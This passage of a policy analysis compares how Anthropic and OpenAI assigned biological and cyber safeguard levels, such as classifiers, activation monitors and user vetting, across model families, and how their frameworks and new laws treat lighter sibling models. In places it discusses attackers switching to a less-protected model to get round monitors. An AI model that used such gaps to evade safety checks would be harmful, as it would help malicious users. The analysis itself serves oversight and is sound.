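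By November 2025, it was becoming harder to rule out that the stronger models had crossed the next threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 after deciding that it did not cross CBRN-4, the threshold about help to state weapons programmes, but admitted that the evidence was "less clear" than it would like. In a trial with experts, participants using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, though their protocols still would not have worked.

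Haiku finally moved to a higher safeguard level in October 2026 with Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic treats as meeting the CB-1 threshold and gives the corresponding automated filters. On four automated tests, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, but lower than Opus 5.

Releasing a new model with heavier safeguards doesn't remove the older, less protected one. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 available after releasing Sonnet 4.5 and has since retired it. But in early October 2026, the company still listed Haiku 4.5 as available in the Claude app, through its API and on two other companies' platforms. The difference between levels matters to an attacker until the developer withdraws the last useful model with lighter safeguards.

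### OpenAI's fast models took nearly nine months

OpenAI released several more fast models before it treated one as High. It called GPT-5.5 Instant its first Instant model at that level, so it must not have treated GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant or GPT-5.3 Instant as High, although the wording of the GPT-5.1 addendum is ambiguous. There was no GPT-5.4 Instant.

The biological results for GPT-5.5 Instant do not look like those of a model that has suddenly become dangerous.

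| Test | Expert benchmark | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 22.1%, median expert | above |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 54%, experts' consensus | below |
| Tacit knowledge | 80%, experts' consensus | just above if refusals and partial answers count as correct, otherwise below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4%, 80th-percentile expert | below, and below the other models in the comparison |

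This resembles the mixed evidence on gpt-5-thinking in August 2025, so taking the same precaution with a fast model was at least consistent. But OpenAI did not explain why GPT-5.5 Instant needed the designation in biology when its predecessors had not.

OpenAI did explain the matching decision in cybersecurity. When it ran GPT-5.5 Instant at "xhigh" reasoning effort, the model came close to GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model. Customers get GPT-5.5 Instant at low effort, but OpenAI based the designation on what the model could do at its best.

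That detail also weakens the old distinction between fast and reasoning models. If a fast model can reason at length, and differs from a reasoning model mainly in how much effort the developer allows it, the distinction is a poor guide to capability. OpenAI has not said that this is why it changed the biological safeguard level.

GPT-5.5 Instant got the same kinds of protection that gpt-5-thinking had received nine months before, including monitors, which earlier fast models had lacked. OpenAI found that the model itself had become worse on some synthetic tests of biological safety, so it repeated the tests with the monitors running and reported a significant improvement.

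### GPT-5.6: one level, but not identical safeguards

Seven weeks later, OpenAI put a whole model family at High. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) applies the designation to Sol, the flagship model; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Readers no longer have to infer any model's level, as they did for the smaller GPT-5 models.

Luna, the cheapest model, was by then quite strong in at least one related field. On HealthBench Professional, a test of help for clinicians, OpenAI reports scores of 55.7 for Luna, 51.8 for GPT-5.5 and 46.2 for GPT-5. Luna scored slightly below GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard (32.0 against 34.7), but OpenAI considers the professional version more informative. Neither test is about pathogens, so the scores show only that a small model can match or beat the previous year's flagship in some technical work.

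OpenAI says it adapted the safeguards to each model's "capability profile". It served Sol and Terra with new activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal calculations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it, but it does not mention these classifiers for Luna. The reason may have more to do with hacking than with biology, because OpenAI also names only Sol and Terra as able to find software vulnerabilities and parts of exploits.

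For the first weeks, OpenAI restricted the whole family to a small group of trusted partners because the US government requested it, not because of the High designation. Everyone else had to wait for the cheap models as well as the flagship, so the lighter siblings did not widen access at launch.

### Splitting by request

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use, and classifiers checked requests to it for biology and chemistry, hacking, attempts to copy the model, and work on frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to the most recent Opus model, and Anthropic told users which model had answered.

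A customer could therefore use the strongest generally available Claude model for most work but get a weaker model's answer to a sensitive biological question. The subject of each request now determined which model answered, whereas in May 2025 the customer had chosen the model and, with it, the safeguards.

GPT-5's router had tended to send difficult biology questions to the stronger, monitored model, whereas Fable 5's classifiers moved biology questions away from the stronger model. Anthropic explained that Opus 5, which had taken over as the fallback by August, was less capable in biology and so could help a malicious user less.

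The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reported the company's case for such strict filters. Anthropic said that Fable 5 could beat experts on some biology tasks, and that its tests had found the model could give a would-be weapon maker significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic was less certain about the later Mythos 5.1, saying it was hard to be fully confident that any model passed even the threshold for known weapons. The difference may partly reflect the statements' purposes, since Anthropic made the first to defend an unpopular restriction and the second to report a formal assessment.

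Anthropic said it had made the classifiers broad and difficult to evade "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and planned to reduce false alarms afterwards. There is no comparable statement about Claude 4.

### Splitting by user and by use

Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity and biology. It continued this arrangement with Mythos 5.1, which it offers through trusted access programmes and its security product, with safeguards meant to support work in those fields. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical capabilities, so no capability test could justify treating them differently, and the difference in treatment depends entirely on who is using the model and for what.

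OpenAI took the same approach further with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-science research model it developed from GPT-5.5. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of the biological risk tests. On a test of practical laboratory work, it scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats, and in those areas it did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computation.

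GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had fewer filters than its less capable sibling, although the logic of 2025 would have given it more. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not use automated monitors to block its answers in real time. The model still refuses requests that would help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI looks for misuse after granting access, but the main safeguard is choosing who can use the model.

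Applicants must show a legitimate scientific purpose, competent oversight and secure systems. OpenAI also verifies private organisations as businesses, and has a separate route for government bodies working on public health or biodefence. Customers must give access only to staff who need the model, and must guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that the plan sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

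Vetting users helps to separate scientists from attackers who ask the same question, which a classifier can't do reliably without knowing who is asking. But if an approved scientist turns malicious, or someone steals an approved account, no monitor will block the answer. The developer is relying on its vetting and on finding the misuse afterwards. Anthropic made a similar trade-off on a smaller scale in 2025, when it gave exemptions to vetted users of Opus 4.

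### A split by model survived one level up

All the Claude models that Anthropic released in September and October 2026 are at CB-1, but their biological safeguards differ. Opus 5.5 has the broad filters that Anthropic developed for Fable 5, which restrict dual-use research as well as help with known weapons. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the narrower filters that Anthropic used for Opus 5.

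Anthropic again cites capability, this time at developing novel weapons. None of these models crosses CB-2, the threshold for help that could let expert teams produce something far worse than past pandemics. But Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is similar to Opus 5 or weaker in this area, and well below Opus 5.5, because it struggles with long, open-ended research. On three tests about known weapons, Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5. The two differ most on extended work, much as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did.

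In its summary for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic places that model "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. In its summary for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic describes the model as weaker than Opus 5 or similar to it. The discrepancy may be loose wording, but it matters because the comparison with Opus 5 is Anthropic's published reason for giving Sonnet 5.5 the narrower filters.

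The new line has already moved once. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. On automated tests related to novel weapons, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. It also scored 42.4% on protein design, compared with 40.4% for Mythos 5 and 20.2% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic still kept the narrower filters on Opus 5, citing additional evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this area.

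Two months later, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same protection as Fable 5.1, including the broad filters, because it had found that Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 on novel weapons. The Opus line had crossed the new boundary even faster than the Sonnet line had crossed the old one. The narrower tier was still useful because Opus 5 could now answer the questions that the stronger models' filters rejected.

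### Why did the lighter tier shrink?

The companies say they extended the stricter safeguards to cheaper models because those models became more capable. The evidence is good for Sonnet 4.5, which overtook Opus 4 on both long virology tasks, and reasonable for Haiku 5.5. It is weaker for GPT-5.5 Instant, because OpenAI published neither a specific biological reason nor a result that clearly set the model apart.

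Cheaper classifiers are another plausible cause, especially for a small model such as Haiku 5.5, and one that neither company has cited. But Anthropic put Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 before it published the cheaper designs, so lower cost can't explain that first and most important change unless Anthropic was already using them.

The companies may also have used the stricter safeguards on every model to reduce testing. Keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 had required a human trial and expert red-teaming. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said that comparing automated scores let it make a "timely" decision. Once the classifiers existed and Anthropic was willing to run them on a cheaper model, ASL-3 was probably the faster route to launch.

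## Do company policies and laws allow two levels in one launch?

In 2025, neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's required every model in a launch to have the same safeguards, so releasing models with different safeguards together broke neither company's rules. Anthropic assessed each model separately, while OpenAI assessed "deployments", which could mean either a single model or a whole product such as GPT-5.

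### Anthropic assessed each model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did not require a full assessment of every new model. Anthropic first compared the new model with the last one it had fully assessed. It then had to carry out a full assessment if either of these was true:

- The new model showed at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky fields. This means that it performed as well as if Anthropic had trained the older model with four times the computing power.
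- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary". A less capable model in the same launch could therefore qualify for release without the tests that Anthropic ran on Sonnet 4.

When Anthropic carried out a full assessment of a model, the policy did not tie the result to the level of any other model in the same launch. The policy also allowed one model to have different levels for security and deployment, because the lower threshold for AI research required ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment standard. The CBRN-3 threshold required both.

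Anthropic said its policy allowed it to use a higher standard for Opus 4 than the model was known to need, but no clause in version 2.2 explicitly allows this. The closest clause sets the default for doubtful cases. It does not quite fit, because Anthropic chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 before it had finished testing the model. The better justification is that the policy sets minimum safeguards and does not forbid stronger ones. On that reading, Anthropic could give Opus 4 extra protection without having to do the same for Sonnet 4.

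The policy also treated weaker models as a possible safety measure. If a model needed ASL-3 and Anthropic could not apply it immediately, it could temporarily switch users to a less capable model for questions on a particular subject. If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. Anthropic later built a similar switch into Fable 5 as a regular feature. Both measures depend on the weaker model being safe enough to replace the stronger one.

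Version 2.2 had no explicit rule about attackers who switch to another model from the same launch. One of its tests for ASL-3 came close, requiring Anthropic to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from "any generally accessible systems". Read literally, this would include Sonnet 4. But the policy's change log uses a similar phrase to distinguish public access from internal use and access for trusted users, so Anthropic probably meant only public versions of the model under ASL-3.

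Anthropic also promised to publish summaries of its capability reports when it deployed a model. That commitment covered Sonnet 4 as well as Opus 4, and the system card has results for both.

### OpenAI assessed each deployment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

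- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as a major new feature or the release of the weights
- a minor update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability (a distilled model is one trained to reproduce the abilities of another, usually larger, model).

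gpt-5-main is hard to place on this list. It would be covered if it counted as a frontier model, but OpenAI does not define that term, and its two examples, o1 and o3, are both reasoning models. If it did not count, the framework would cover it only if it had a plausible chance of reaching the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in unclear cases. Because OpenAI's system card gives no biological level for gpt-5-main, outsiders cannot tell whether the group judged the model to be below High or outside the framework altogether.

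OpenAI also says that a model distilled from one below the High threshold will not ordinarily need more safeguards, but it gives no matching rule for a model distilled from one treated as High. That second rule would matter more in a split launch.

The answer also changes if the deployment was GPT-5 as a whole. OpenAI's tests are meant to use a system's most capable settings, which here would be gpt-5-thinking or its pro setting. The whole product would then count as High, and the Safeguards Report would have to cover every plausible way to cause severe harm with it, including through the fast model.

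OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have required the same monitors on every model. It requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group could have accepted monitors on gpt-5-thinking alone if it had evidence that gpt-5-main added little risk.

OpenAI's leadership, which has the final say, may also accept any remaining risk. Separately, the framework lets OpenAI lower the safeguards normally required if the company rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

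Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception, under which the company would also have to press the US government for regulation. Both exceptions concern other developers' models, so neither company could use them to argue that its stronger model needed less protection because its own weaker model was already available.

OpenAI promises that for "major deployments" it will publish capability results in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model. GPT-5 as a whole was clearly a major deployment, but OpenAI's framework does not make clear whether gpt-5-main was one by itself. If it was, OpenAI should have published a biological result for it, at least in summary. If it was only part of a larger deployment, the results for gpt-5-thinking may have been enough.

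Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. Their conclusion that it guarantees no risk mitigation is too sweeping, because it does require safeguards for a High model before release. But the conclusion fits the question of coverage well, because a group appointed by OpenAI's leadership decides which unclear cases the framework covers, and OpenAI does not promise to publish those decisions.

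### Do the current policies still work model by model?

Anthropic's current policy still covers individual models, but on a different schedule. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as in force. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires Anthropic to produce a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models. The company must assess each one, but it may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

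A lighter sibling is no longer exempt from assessment just because it is only slightly better than an older model, but readers may have to wait for the results. A report can describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published a report on 31 January covering its models as of 1 January, a model released on 2 January could be left out until the next report, which might not appear until the end of July. That wait of almost seven months would be longer than the 130 days Sonnet 4 spent as Anthropic's newest Sonnet model.

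Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis sooner if a new public model is significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The stronger model in a split launch might meet that condition, but the weaker one almost certainly would not. Anthropic still publishes system cards with new models, so the wait for risk information may be shorter in practice.

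Version 3.4 also drops the default of applying ASL-3 in cases of doubt, which was very important for Sonnet 4. Anthropic must now discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. It can still be cautious in doubtful cases, but the policy no longer requires it to apply ASL-3.

The new policy better addresses switching between models released together in one respect. For known biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that using their "product surfaces" will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. An attacker who moves from one model to another in the same app is still using the developer's products, so a good argument would have to cover both models. Anthropic says it expects to meet this standard continuously, but does not guarantee it.

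Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can now depend on how fast the company expects AI to improve, rather than on a particular model. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met that threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because one is about the company and the other is about a model. In biology, Anthropic still makes a separate finding for each new model.

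Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a single model, Astra, had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI was therefore still assigning levels to individual models, as it had for the three GPT-5.6 models in June.

### A launch shaped like GPT-5

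Suppose a developer releases a reasoning model, a fast model and a router that chooses between them. It fully assessed its previous model three months ago. The reasoning model has six times the previous model's effective compute, and the fast model has two times the previous model's. The developer puts biological monitors only on the reasoning model.

| Policy | Must the developer assess the fast model? | Must it publish the results? |
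|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 2.2 (2025) | no, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer orders it | only if it writes a capability report |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | yes, if the Safety Advisory Group considers it covered | unclear if it is part of a larger deployment |
| Anthropic's version 3.4 (2026) | yes, possibly together with similar models | yes, in a later Risk Report |

Under version 2.2, if the last full assessment had been seven months ago, the six-month rule would require full assessments of both new models. But if the developer assessed the reasoning model first, that model would become the new point of comparison. The fast model would be weaker and only slightly newer, so it would not need a full assessment. The policy does not specify whether the fast model should then stay at ASL-2 or get the same level as the reasoning model.

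Version 2.2 has no rule for a product that combines several models, as a router does. Under OpenAI's framework, a router could count as a significant new feature, which would require the company to reassess the models. Under version 3.4, the developer could try to analyse the two models together, but the grouping would be hard to justify when only one has monitors.

### What public rules add

Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But following a company policy is not the same as complying with a law. Anthropic, for example, addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

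The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, after Claude 4's release and five days before GPT-5's. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. By 13 August, METR (2025) had written an example company safety framework based mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

That chapter includes provisions for models similar to one the developer has already assessed, which could reduce the work of assessing a less capable model in the same launch. But relying on the stronger model's assessment makes sense only if the two models also have similar safeguards. If a developer judges its reasoning model safe because of its monitors, that judgment is weak evidence that a fast model without monitors is safe. An older model released without monitors would be a better comparison, as Sonnet 3.7 was for Sonnet 4.

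SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it did not apply to either launch. It requires reports on new and substantially modified frontier models, even when they share a product name with another model. In a launch like GPT-5, the developer would have to report on the fast model if that model was itself a new or substantially modified frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

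A published framework can describe how a company decides which models in a launch to test, and an auditor might check whether the company followed it, but neither the framework nor the audit would necessarily show how a lighter model scored. Any duty to publish those results would have to come from separate provisions on model reports.
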